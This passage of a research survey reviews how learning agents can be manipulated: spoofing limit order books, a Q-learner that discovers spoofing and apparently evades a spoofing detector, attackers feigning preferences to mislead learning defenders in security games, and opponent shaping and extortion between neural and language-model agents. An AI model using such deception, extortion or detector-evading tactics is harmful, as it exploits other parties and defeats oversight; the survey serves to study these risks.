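Other traders form beliefs from past orders, so false orders can keep misleading them after the spoofer has cancelled them. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) studied one such strategy, heuristic belief learning, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*. The trader estimates each possible bid's chance of success from the orders that other traders accepted or left unfilled during the last few trades. It then chooses the bid with the highest expected profit.

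Suppose an asset is worth 110 to a trader and the best bid is 100. The trader's records contain six signs that a bid of 99 would succeed and four that it would fail, so it estimates a 60% chance of success and an expected profit of 6.6. It estimates a 70% chance for a bid of 101, but the expected profit is lower, at 6.3, so it bids 99. If a spoofer's unfilled orders at 99 add the equivalent of 20 failures, the estimated chance at 99 falls to 20% and the expected profit to 2.2. The expected profit at 101 is still 6.3, so the trader now bids 101.

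Wang and colleagues simulated markets with 28 or 65 traders, who could choose between belief-learning rules and simpler rules that ignore other traders' past orders. A spoofer kept a fake buy order for 200 units just below the best bid. The researchers assumed that the spoofer could always move this order before anyone traded against it, so spoofing carried no risk.

| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
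|---|---|---|
| Average change in belief learners' total gains | −184 | −238 |
| Average change in other traders' total gains | +19 | +40 |
| Net loss as a share of the maximum possible gains from trade | 0.9% | 0.5% |

These losses are small compared with the benefits of learning from the order book. When traders could change their rules in response to spoofing, fewer used belief learning, but some still did. Traders may therefore have good reason to keep using a rule that a rival can exploit.

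Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable, and harmed other traders less, in simulated markets with high liquidity, where traders can buy or sell large amounts without moving the price much.

There is less evidence about how easily false orders could move prices in real markets. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a model to predict how each new order would affect cryptocurrency prices on Coinbase. They estimated that 31% of large orders could have been used to spoof the market. This figure measures the opportunity for spoofing, not how often it happened, because an honest order can have the same effect on prices as a false one.

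### An algorithm that discovers spoofing

A trading algorithm can learn to spoof even if its designer never intended it to. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) simulated a stock market with 1,000 ordinary traders, who relied on their own estimates of the stock's value, and ten high-speed traders, who used a fixed rule to predict prices from the order book. He added a Q-learner that was rewarded only for profit. It could buy, sell, place buy orders below the current price, and cancel those orders.

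The next table compares the Q-learner with trading programs that Byrd wrote by hand. The last column adds up his averages for the ten order-book traders.

| Trading agent | Its average daily profit | Total daily loss of the ten order-book traders |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest program | $517 | $13,000 |
| Q-learner that can't place or cancel false orders | $405 | $14,000 |
| Hand-written spoofing program | $48,627 | $1.4 million |
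| Unrestricted Q-learner, orders of 1,500 shares | $120,997 | $5.0 million |
| Unrestricted Q-learner, orders of 2,500 shares | $61,764 | $7.0 million |

The unrestricted Q-learner discovered spoofing by trial and error. Byrd trained a detector to recognise spoofing, and on its scale from 0 to 1 the Q-learner averaged 0.755, compared with 0.842 for the hand-written spoofer and 0 for the honest program.

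With orders of 2,500 shares, the spoofer received less than 1% of the $7.0 million that the order-book traders lost, and nearly all the rest went to the ordinary traders. Increasing the order size from 1,500 to 2,500 shares halved the spoofer's profit but raised the order-book traders' losses by 40%. An attacker that wanted to cause damage would therefore choose larger orders than one that wanted to make money.

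The losses are probably much larger than they would be in a real market, because Byrd's order-book traders keep applying the same rule, while a firm that lost half a million dollars a day would soon switch its software off.

Byrd also tried to stop the Q-learner from spoofing by reducing its reward when the detector flagged its behaviour or by making flagged actions less likely. Its detector score fell to between 0.04 and 0.07. Its profit fell to about $20,000 a day, still about 40 times the honest program's profit, and the order-book traders still lost nearly $800,000. The Q-learner may therefore have learned to mislead other traders in ways that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that his method can prevent only behaviour that the detector recognises.

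### Concealing part of the order book

An exchange can't easily identify spoofers from their cancellations, because honest traders also cancel most of their orders. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman) cites an estimate that traders on Nasdaq cancel 95% of their limit orders, half of them within a second. The paper proposes hiding the most competitive orders from all traders instead of trying to identify spoofers.

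Suppose the three highest bids are 100, 98 and 95. An exchange that hides one price level on each side shows only the bids of 98 and 95. A spoofer can't see the bid of 100, so it can't tell whether a false order at 99 would be safely behind a higher bid or would be the best bid, which another trader could accept. To avoid that risk, it has to place the order at 97, just below the highest visible bid, where it affects other traders' beliefs less.

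Wang and colleagues tested this remedy in simulated markets with 64 traders and one potential spoofer. They compared hiding one, two or four price levels with hiding none. Hiding one or two levels made the traders better off in two of the three types of market, even though they had less information to learn from. In the third, where the asset's value changed sharply, hiding even one level made them worse off, because hidden orders were often out of date by the time they became visible. Hiding four levels could cause many traders to abandon belief learning.

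A spoofer can try to uncover the hidden prices by placing small orders at gradually higher prices. In one market with a single hidden price level, a spoofer that raised its price by one unit per attempt had to be willing to place up to 16 of these orders at a time to earn more than it would without probing. Larger steps required fewer attempts but made it more likely that someone would accept the order.

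Wang and colleagues conclude that the effort and risk of probing exceed the gains. Their results only partly support this conclusion, because probing increased the spoofer's profit in some of the simulated markets, in one case with just a single attempt at a time. The case against probing therefore depends partly on the risk of getting caught, which the simulated profits don't include.

### The legal position

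Spoofing is illegal in the United States. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". According to Byrd, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one with a $920 million settlement.

Because spoofing requires intent, it is unclear how the law applies to an algorithm that discovers spoofing by itself. Under the Commission's guidance, reckless trading doesn't count as spoofing, and Byrd infers that accidental spoofing by a learning algorithm may not be a violation. The question may soon matter in practice. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) argue in *Spoofing and Manipulating* that conditions on Nasdaq make it easy for algorithms to learn to manipulate the order book unintentionally.

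The law on adversarial collusion is less settled, because competition law usually targets agreements between firms and the attacker acts alone. Rocher and colleagues noted in 2023 that European court judgments gave firms considerable freedom to set their own prices, and that US Justice Department officials had suggested that algorithmic collusion was legal without an agreement. A European authority might still have a case if the competitor knew that a rival was manipulating its software and let it continue, or if the attacker dominated the market.

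Grondin and colleagues interpret a 2024 brief from the US Federal Trade Commission to mean that using a shared pricing algorithm, or agreeing on its settings, is illegal under existing rules. Adversarial collusion requires neither a shared algorithm nor an agreement on settings. Rocher and colleagues suggest that regulators could presume it unlawful for a firm's software to maximise shared profits, unless the firm can show otherwise.

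## Can an attacker mislead a defender that learns from its behaviour?

Airports, coast guards and wildlife rangers rarely have enough guards to protect every target all the time, so they vary their patrols at random. Researchers model this as a security game, in which a defender chooses how often to guard each target and an attacker studies the patrols before picking a target. The attacker knows the probabilities but not where the guards will be on a given day. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) lists Los Angeles Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service among the users of scheduling systems based on such models.

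The defender commits first in these games, so it hopes to earn its Stackelberg value. To find the best patrol, it must know what each target is worth to the attacker. A defender that doesn't know can try a series of patrols, record which target the attacker chooses each time, and infer the attacker's payoffs. An attacker that expects this can choose targets that lead the defender to infer the wrong payoffs.

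### Feigning other preferences

In an example from Gan, Guo and colleagues, one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses a point if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 points for a successful attack on A, 1 point for a successful attack on B, and nothing for a failed attack.

A defender that knew these payoffs would guard A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. The attacker would then expect 3/4 of a point from either target. The defender prefers an attack on A, which it guards more often, and can make A the attacker's better choice by guarding it very slightly less. The defender then loses only about 1/4 of a point a round.

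Now suppose the attacker behaves as if both targets were worth 1 point. When the defender guards A 60% of the time, the attacker attacks B, which earns it 0.6 points on average instead of the 1.2 it would have earned from A. The defender concludes that the attacker values the targets equally and splits its time evenly between them, and the attacker then attacks A.

| | Time guarding A | Time guarding B | Attacker's average | Defender's average |
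|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attacker | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Attacker that feigns equal values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | −1/2 |

The lie cost the attacker 0.6 points during that test and earns it an extra 0.75 points in every later round.

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, call this imitative deception. The attacker chooses a set of false payoffs and always responds as an attacker with those payoffs would. Unlike the attacker in the "bluff and bash" attacks described earlier, it never drops the pretence. An attacker that really valued the targets equally would also be willing to attack A under an even split, so the defender sees nothing suspicious.

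The attacker's 3/2 is also its Stackelberg value in this game, so it does as well by lying as it would by committing first, even though the defender formally moves first. If the attacker could commit first, it would attack A just under half the time, the defender would always guard B, and the attacker would again average about 3/2.

### The most profitable lie

The even split that the defender ended up with guarantees it an average payoff of −1/2 whichever target the attacker chooses, and no other patrol guarantees more. Gan, Guo and colleagues proved that in any security game of this kind, an attacker that sticks to its pretence can do no better than to lead the defender to the patrol with the highest guaranteed payoff.

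This is because the defender never accepts less than this guarantee. If it expects an attack on a certain target, it guards that target at least as heavily as the guaranteed patrol does, so lying cannot get the attacker a target with less protection than it has under that patrol. The guaranteed patrol leaves every target at this minimum level at the same time, so the attacker can choose whichever one it prefers.

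If the guaranteed patrol guards every target some of the time but none all of the time, the attacker can get the defender to choose it by pretending that the game is zero-sum. The defender then learns nothing useful, because it could have worked out the same patrol from its own payoffs alone.

The guarantee can fail if the attacker later drops its pretence. In the two-target game, the attacker could pretend that B is worth 9 points and A only 1. The defender would guard B 90% of the time, and the attacker could then switch to A and earn an average of 2.7 points. Gan, Guo and colleagues exclude such switches because they would alert the defender. They also leave out both sides' losses during the learning phase because they assume the defender will use the learned patrol for a long time.

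### False payoffs in other games

Outside security games, the defender's guaranteed payoff still determines which lies can work, although the best lie need not make the game look zero-sum. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that commits to a strategy and an attacker that can feign any payoffs. They proved that the attacker can induce an outcome if and only if that outcome gives the learner at least its guaranteed minimum payoff.

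To find its best lie, the attacker solves a linear program for each of its own actions. The program finds the learner strategy that gives the attacker the highest payoff with that action while leaving the learner at least its minimum. The attacker then constructs false payoffs that make the best of these outcomes look optimal to the learner. Birmpas and colleagues showed that the calculation takes polynomial time. If several outcomes would look equally good to the learner, the attacker can adjust the false payoffs so that only one looks best, giving up an arbitrarily small amount of its own payoff.

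One example resembles bargaining. In each round, the learner decides who gets a point, but neither player gets it unless the attacker takes part. The attacker can instead stay out and collect 0.1. Against an honest attacker, the learner keeps the point 90% of the time. If the attacker behaves as if staying out were worth 0.99, the learner keeps the point only 1% of the time, and the attacker's average rises from 0.1 to 0.99.

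An attacker's lie can also help the learner. Gan, Xu and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the attacker pretends to prefer mutual cooperation. The learner then commits to cooperating, and each player loses 1 point instead of 2.

### Attackers that must learn first

These calculations require the attacker to know the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the attacker can learn what it needs about them by pretending to have various payoffs of its own and observing how the learner responds. For example, if the attacker behaves as if one of its actions were always best, the learner's commitment reveals the learner's best reply to that action. If two outcomes are both optimal for the learner under the same false payoffs, the attacker knows that the learner values them equally. The attacker can find its best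 lie with a polynomial number of such tests.

The learner has to treat each test as an encounter with a new rival, because otherwise it would notice that its rival's preferences keep changing. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is realistic on online platforms, where one person can open many accounts. Their method also lets the attacker ask whether a given outcome is optimal for the learner. They leave open whether an attacker could succeed if it saw only the one strategy the learner chose.

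*Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) studies a learner that never tries to infer its rival's payoffs. Each round, the learner plays one action, the attacker sees it and responds, and the learner updates a no-regret rule such as EXP3. In the paper's example, each cell gives the attacker's payoff first.

| | Learner: top | Learner: bottom |
|---|---|---|
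| **Attacker: left** | 0.1, 0.3 | 1, 0.2 |
| **Attacker: right** | 0.05, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3 |

An honest attacker always responds with left. The learner then gets more from top than from bottom, so it plays top, and the attacker gets 0.1 a round. A manipulative attacker responds to top with right instead. This lowers its own payoff by 0.05 each time, but the learner now gets 0.1 from playing top, so it switches to bottom. The attacker responds to bottom with left and gets 1 point.

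The learner's regret guarantee doesn't help. Even policy regret, which takes the attacker's reactions into account, is close to zero here, because the attacker would have punished top however often the learner played it.

In a simulated game with five actions per player and random payoffs, manipulation raised the attacker's average payoff by about 0.22 when it knew the payoffs. In another simulation, where the attacker had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations, the gain was about 0.3. Yu and Chen argue that an attacker that sees only its own payoffs cannot manipulate the learner and should respond honestly. That may be too strong, since Chen and colleagues show that the learner's choices also reveal something about its payoffs.

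### Choosing a policy that anticipates lies

A defender can decide in advance how it will respond to each set of preferences it might infer, and choose these responses so that an attacker gains nothing by lying. In the two-target game, suppose the defender knows that A is worth either 3 points or 1 to the attacker. If the attacker seems to value the targets equally, the defender splits its time evenly but guards B very slightly less, so that an attacker with those preferences would choose B. An attacker that was only pretending to have them would also have to choose B to keep its lie hidden, and would earn only about 1/2 a point per round, less than the 3/4 it gets by being honest. The defender loses almost nothing, because under an even split it does equally well whichever target the attacker chooses.

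This adjustment works only against the lie it was designed for. If the attacker could also pretend that A was worth 1.01, the defender would guard the two targets almost equally and steer the attack towards A, and the attacker would again earn nearly 3/2 by lying. The defender also cannot always guard B slightly less than the calculated amount, because an honest attacker would then switch to B, and the defender would lose 0.76 a round instead of 0.25.

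Gan, Guo and colleagues developed an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy when the defender has a list of possible attacker types. They score a policy by the fraction of the payoff it would get against an honest attacker that the defender keeps in the worst case, after shifting all payoffs so that none is negative. A binary search finds the highest achievable fraction. To test whether a fraction is achievable, the algorithm goes through the types in order, starting with the one against which the defender would do best if the attacker were honest. For each type, it calculates how heavily the defender must guard each target to keep that fraction and to stop the types already considered from gaining by imitating this one. Under the resulting policy, every type does best by being honest.

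For a long or unknown list of types, they suggest a simpler method. When several targets are equally attractive to the type the attacker appears to be, the defender randomises which one it steers the attacker towards, favouring those where an attack would do the defender least harm. In the two-target game, an attacker that feigned equal values would be sent to A and B equally often and average 1 point a round. It would gain 1/4 of a point more by lying than by being honest, compared with 3/4 without the randomisation.

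In tests on randomly generated games, the defender usually lost very little by ignoring deception. The loss became large when the researchers added an attacker type whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because the other types could then imitate it. The best policy recovered much of this loss, and sometimes nearly all of it. A defender therefore has more reason to worry about deception if it considers a purely hostile attacker plausible.

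Planning for an attacker that may pretend to be another type is much harder in general Stackelberg games. Gan, Xu and colleagues proved that even approximating the defender's best policy within any useful factor is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable if the defender can randomise over several strategies for each apparent type and uses only policies that make honesty the attacker's best choice.

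### Reacting slowly

A defender can discourage an impatient attacker from lying by delaying its response, just as a seller facing impatient buyers can update its prices slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) models this impatience with a discount factor of $\gamma$ per round, which can also represent the chance that the attacker will still be active in the next round.

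If the defender waits $D$ rounds before using any observation, a lie cannot affect the patrol until then. With payoffs between 0 and 1, everything the attacker could gain after that is worth at most $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ today. To ensure that the attacker never gives up more than $\varepsilon$ in a round, the defender needs a delay of

$$D=\left\lceil T_\gamma\ln\frac{T_\gamma}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil,\qquad T_\gamma=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

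For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 70 rounds if $\gamma = 0.9$ and 922 rounds if $\gamma = 0.99$. With one patrol a day, the delays would be ten weeks and two and a half years.

Even with delay, an attacker can sometimes mislead the defender while losing little. If the defender in the two-target game guards A 74% of the time, the attacker expects 0.78 points from A and 0.74 from B, so it loses only 0.04 points by attacking B. The defender therefore needs a learning method that tolerates misleading choices when the targets' expected payoffs are nearly equal.

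Haghtalab and colleagues designed an algorithm called Clinch. It keeps a lower and an upper limit on how much protection each target should get, and tries a patrol in the middle of the remaining range. If the attacker still chooses a target, that target needs at least about its current level of protection, so Clinch raises the lower limit, leaving a margin for small lies by the attacker. With $n$ targets, Clinch needs a number of tests roughly proportional to $n$, whereas the best earlier method needed on the order of $n^3$. During the delay before the defender acts on a response, it uses the best patrol it has found so far.

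Over $T$ rounds, the defender's total loss compared with its Stackelberg value is at most of order $n(\log T+T_\gamma)$, up to smaller logarithmic factors. If the defender doesn't know how patient the attacker is, it can run copies of the method with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, which multiplies the bound by roughly $\log T$. The bound grows with $T_\gamma$, so the method offers no useful guarantee against a fully patient attacker. The analysis also assumes that the attacker's payoffs stay the same, but the prices that motivate poachers may change long before a two-year delay ends.

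### Do real attackers behave this way?

Gan, Xu and colleagues expect imitation to be the most common form of deception in practice, because it is the simplest. Their experiments use randomly generated games, as do those of Gan, Guo and colleagues and those of Yu and Chen. These experiments measure how much an attacker could gain from deception, but not how often real attackers try it.

The strategy is demanding because the attacker has to know that the defender is learning, pass up better targets while it learns, and remain active long enough to benefit. If many poachers hunt in the same area, one who misleads the rangers bears all the losses but shares the benefit with the others. Deception seems more likely when one organised group faces the same defender repeatedly, or on online platforms where false identities are easy to create.

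Records of attacks alone could not show whether an attacker was being deceptive, because an attacker who consistently imitates different preferences leaves the same record as one who really has them. Investigators would need independent evidence of what the targets were worth to the attacker, such as black-market prices for wildlife products, and would still have to distinguish deliberate deception from ordinary mistakes. This distinction also matters for defence. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that earlier methods designed to tolerate human error in attackers' choices are not robust to choices made to mislead.

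## Can neural-network and language-model agents exploit each other's learning?

Most of the learners described so far keep a short list of totals, counts or probabilities. A neural network instead stores what it has learned in its parameters, which training adjusts slightly after each batch of games. Its rivals' moves are part of the training data, so a rival can influence the adjustments. Opponent shaping means training an agent to account for how its actions change what the other agents learn.

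Most of the experiments use a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the most common version, every payoff is zero or a loss. The attacker's payoff again comes first.

| | Learner: cooperate | Learner: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker: cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Attacker: defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Two agents that ignore each other's learning usually end up defecting, each scoring about −2 a round on average.

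### Looking one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method known as LOLA. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_L$ be the parameters of the attacker and the learner, and $V_A$ and $V_L$ their expected total payoffs. A "naive" learner treats the attacker as fixed and takes a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises its own payoff:

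$$\Delta\theta_L=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_L}V_L(\theta_A,\theta_L).$$

A LOLA attacker tries to raise $V_A(\theta_A,\theta_L+\Delta\theta_L)$, its payoff after the learner has taken this step. Its update is

$$\theta_A\leftarrow\theta_A+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_A}V_A+\delta\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\theta_L}V_A\bigr)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_A}\nabla_{\theta_L}V_L,$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's own step size. The $\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_A}V_A$ term improves the attacker's payoff against the learner's current policy. The last term steers the learner. It combines the effect of the attacker's policy on the learner's next step with the value of that step to the attacker.

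Matching pennies is a simple example in which each player has one parameter, its probability of showing heads. Suppose the attacker, who wins when the coins differ, shows heads 70% of the time and the learner shows heads 40% of the time. The attacker would immediately win more often by showing heads more, so its ordinary gradient is +0.4. But this would also teach the learner to show heads, so the steering term is $-3.2\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, the total is +0.08, and the attacker barely raises its probability of heads. With $\eta=0.2$, the total is −0.24, and the attacker moves back towards an even mix.

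To calculate this update, the attacker must know the learner's payoffs, its current parameters, its learning rule and its step size. *COLA* (2022) points out that the step size a LOLA agent assumes may differ from the real one. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the learner's parameters from its moves, using the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns a point for any coin, but its rival loses 2 points if the coin was the rival's colour. Two LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could see each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them.

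In the prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA attacker averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners, who averaged −1.99 each, so the attacker's gain didn't come at the learner's expense. Foerster and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could exploit LOLA by anticipating a LOLA update instead of a naive one. This attacker averaged −1.17, slightly worse than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA agents average against each other, but they warned that an attacker with a broader search method might succeed.

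### Planning over the whole course of learning

LOLA looks only one update ahead, so it can't plan to lure a learner for many rounds and profit later. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, developed a method called M-FOS that can. It treats the learner's whole course of learning as one long game, in which each move is a choice of policy for the next episode. Training an attacker for the prisoner's dilemma works like this:

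1. The attacker and a new learner start with random policies.
2. They play an episode. The learner updates its policy by its usual rule, and the attacker's neural network chooses the attacker's next policy.
3. After 100 episodes, the training method adjusts the attacker's network to raise its total payoff over the whole run.
4. The process starts again with another new learner.

The attacker discovers by trial and error how the learner reacts, so it needs no model of the learning rule. Lu and colleagues trained the attacker with two methods: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning, and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations. Each cell in the next table gives the attacker's average payoff per round, then the learner's.

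| Attacker | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.98, −1.98 | −1.52, −1.30 |
| LOLA | −1.30, −1.52 | −1.09, −1.09 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | −0.51, −2.14 | −1.03, −1.02 |
| M-FOS, trained with a genetic algorithm | −0.75, −1.69 | −0.73, −2.09 |

The results depend heavily on the training method. The attacker trained with PPO did best against the naive learner but gained no advantage over LOLA, while the one trained with the genetic algorithm did exploit LOLA. The paper's main results use the better method for each opponent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites M-FOS as a demonstration of "robust" opponent shaping, which seems too strong given this dependence.

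### Extortion

M-FOS also rediscovered a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortionate strategy ties the two players' payoffs together so that the attacker gets most of the benefit from any cooperation. For example, an attacker could cooperate with these probabilities:

| Outcome of the previous round | Attacker's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
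| Only the attacker defected | 0.5 |
| Only the learner defected | 0.3 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The attacker's average payoff is then above −2 by three times as much as the learner's, whatever the learner does. The learner does best by always cooperating, which gives it −1.57 a round and the attacker −0.71.

Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS against a learner that saw the attacker's next policy and played a best response to it. M-FOS scored −0.71, and the two players' payoffs were almost linearly related, as is characteristic of extortion.

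Against the naive learner, M-FOS copied the learner's previous move until the learner was cooperating reliably, then switched repeatedly between an extortionate policy and outright defection. The learner averaged −2.14, although it could have guaranteed at least −2 by always defecting. Extortion alone can't push a best-responding learner below −2. M-FOS pushed the naive learner below −2 because that learner adapts gradually, which is the same weakness that "bluff and bash" exploited.

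The attacker's own score is less remarkable. A best-responding learner never accepts less than −2 a round, so a fixed policy can earn at most −0.5 from it. M-FOS averaged −0.51, including the time it spent teaching the learner to cooperate. Its manipulation clearly harmed the learner, but these figures don't show that M-FOS earned more than the best fixed policy would have.

Matching pennies gives clearer evidence of a gain from manipulation, because commitment earns nothing in that game. M-FOS averaged 0.20 points a round against a naive learner, compared with 0.02 for LOLA. LOLA gradually settled on an even mix of heads and tails, while M-FOS kept making the learner play predictably. Chakraborty and Sen's attacker averaged 0 against a gradient learner in the same game, but their learner had only one probability to adjust. A learner that reacts to the previous round has several, which probably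 gives the attacker more to exploit. Some of M-FOS's gain may also come from the naive learner's random starting policy.

M-FOS lost to LOLA in a game of chicken where each player loses 100 points in a crash. After its first update, LOLA usually committed to driving straight, and M-FOS, which started from a random policy, had to give way. M-FOS averaged −0.94 points and LOLA 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its starting policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

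### How much practice the attacker needs

An M-FOS attacker must be able to practise against learners that use its target's learning rule, though it doesn't have to know the rule itself. In the matrix games, each PPO training batch contained 4,096 runs of 100 learner updates, or about 410,000 updates. A real rival may have only one chance to influence a particular learner, so it would need copies of the learner, or a good enough simulation, to prepare on this scale.

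The attacker in these games also saw the learner's exact policy before choosing its own. Lu and colleagues removed this advantage in the Coin Game, where their attacker, M-FOS, saw only how the learner had played. M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner scored −24.62, while two ordinary PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. Attackers can therefore shape a neural-network learner without access to its parameters, at least on a three-by-three grid.

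M-FOS uses one network to play and another to steer. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies the method for larger games by giving the attacker a single recurrent network, whose memory carries over from one episode to the next and so records how the learner is changing.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, identified a flaw in how M-FOS judges its actions. Neural-network learners usually update from many games played in parallel. If there are 100 games, the attacker's action in one of them has only a small effect on the update, but the updated policy then affects all 100. The attacker should therefore credit an action in game $b$ with

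$$\frac1B\Bigl[\,r_b^{\text{now}}+\sum_{b'=1}^{B}r_{b'}^{\text{later}}\Bigr],$$

where $B$ is the number of parallel games, $r_b^{\text{now}}$ is what the attacker earns in the rest of the current episode of that game, and $r_{b'}^{\text{later}}$ is what it earns in all later episodes of game $b'$. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode, so it can miss the benefit of steering. The corrected method requires no access to the learner's policy or rule, and Meulemans and colleagues report that it performs significantly better than earlier methods of this type.

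### Language-model agents

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) report what they believe is the first study of opponent shaping between language models. Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model that Google released in 2024. The researchers gave each copy a text description of the game and asked it to reply with a single letter, such as C to cooperate or D to defect.

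Both models learned by PPO, which adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The learner saw the previous round's moves and updated after every 20-round episode. The attacker also saw a count of every outcome so far and updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for the effects of its play on the learner's updates. Garcia Segura and colleagues call this method ShapeLLM.

They used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In their version of matching pennies, the attacker wins when the coins match. In chicken, each driver gets 2 points if both swerve and loses 5 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3.

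The next table shows averages over five training runs with different random seeds, or ten for the two ordinary learners in chicken. The last column shows the most an attacker could earn with a fixed policy against a learner that best-responds.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Attacker | Learner | Limit for a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 3.67 |
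| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |

In chicken, the attacker earned only what it could have earned by committing to go straight. In the other two games, it earned more than any fixed policy could, which indicates that it gained from manipulation.

These gains depended on weaknesses in the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner kept cooperating while the attacker defected almost every time, although the learner could have guaranteed itself 1 point a round by always defecting. It probably defected too rarely to get much evidence of what defecting would earn. In matching pennies, an attacker that wins nearly every round must predict nearly all of the learner's moves. A no-regret learner would have kept its average loss close to zero in a long game, but PPO does not guarantee this.

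The results were fairly robust when Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the attacker earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against learners that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. When the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, the attacker's average fell to 3.50 and the learner's rose to 0.53. An ordinary learner gained no advantage from a running count of the outcomes in each episode in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the attacker's success.

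However, the researchers adjusted the attacker's training settings for each game, partly because results with the default settings varied widely between seeds. An attacker facing an unfamiliar learner might have no chance to do this. The payoffs in the table also come from 100 games played after training, so they exclude whatever the attacker gave up while shaping the learner.

Gemma-2-2b-it has about two billion parameters, and in these experiments it answered with one letter without reasoning first. Leading models in 2026 are much more capable and can reason at length before they act, which might help them recognise manipulation or carry it out. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open how a model's size affects either ability. Their agents also knew the payoff table and couldn't negotiate, threaten or make promises, as agents that communicate in ordinary language could.

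The attack also requires the learner to train on its games against the attacker, so it would not work on a model whose company never trains it on such interactions.

### Agents that adapt without retraining

A model with fixed parameters can still adapt to earlier events in the same conversation or game, which researchers call in-context learning. An attacker can target this adaptation too, because the model's behaviour depends on the attacker's past moves.

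Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested this in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. They trained a sequence model, which predicts what comes next from the game so far, against many different randomly chosen fixed policies. The model wasn't given its opponent's policy, so it learned to infer the policy from the opponent's moves and play the best response within a single game.

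They then froze this model and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the model by rewarding cooperation just enough to sustain it while taking a larger share of the payoff. The result held on average across ten random seeds.

The model's parameters were fixed, as in the attacks on frozen policies described at the start, but here the attacker exploited how the model adapted during each game. A frozen model is also easier to practise against, because it starts every new game in the same state and an attacker can repeat its attempts any number of times. Anyone with access to a widely available language model could practise against it in the same way.

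Weis and colleagues trained small networks for this one game. They expect their findings to extend to large language models, which also learn in context, but they didn't test any. A language model that has read about extortion and the prisoner's dilemma might respond differently from a network that has only learned to find the best reply.

### When shaping produces cooperation

An agent that extorts its rival has to reward the rival for cooperating, so two such agents give each other a reason to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues trained two extortionate agents against each other, both became more cooperative, first within each game and then in their parameters.

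They also found that agents could learn to cooperate without separate stages of training, by playing half their games against another learning agent and half against random fixed policies. When the agents trained only against each other, they ended up defecting. Agents also ended up defecting if they were told at the start which policy or type of opponent they faced, because they then had no need to adapt during the game. Cooperation therefore required the same adaptability that made agents vulnerable to extortion.

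Earlier methods produced similar results. Two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the rival's last move. They averaged −1.04 each, and two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01. Lu and colleagues trained the M-FOS agents mainly against naive learners at first, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents, because training M-FOS agents only against each other can give unstable results.

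Mutual shaping can also harm both agents. In Lu and colleagues' game of chicken, two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each because both drove straight, expecting the other to learn to swerve. *COLA* calls this kind of behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape its rival without having to adapt in return.

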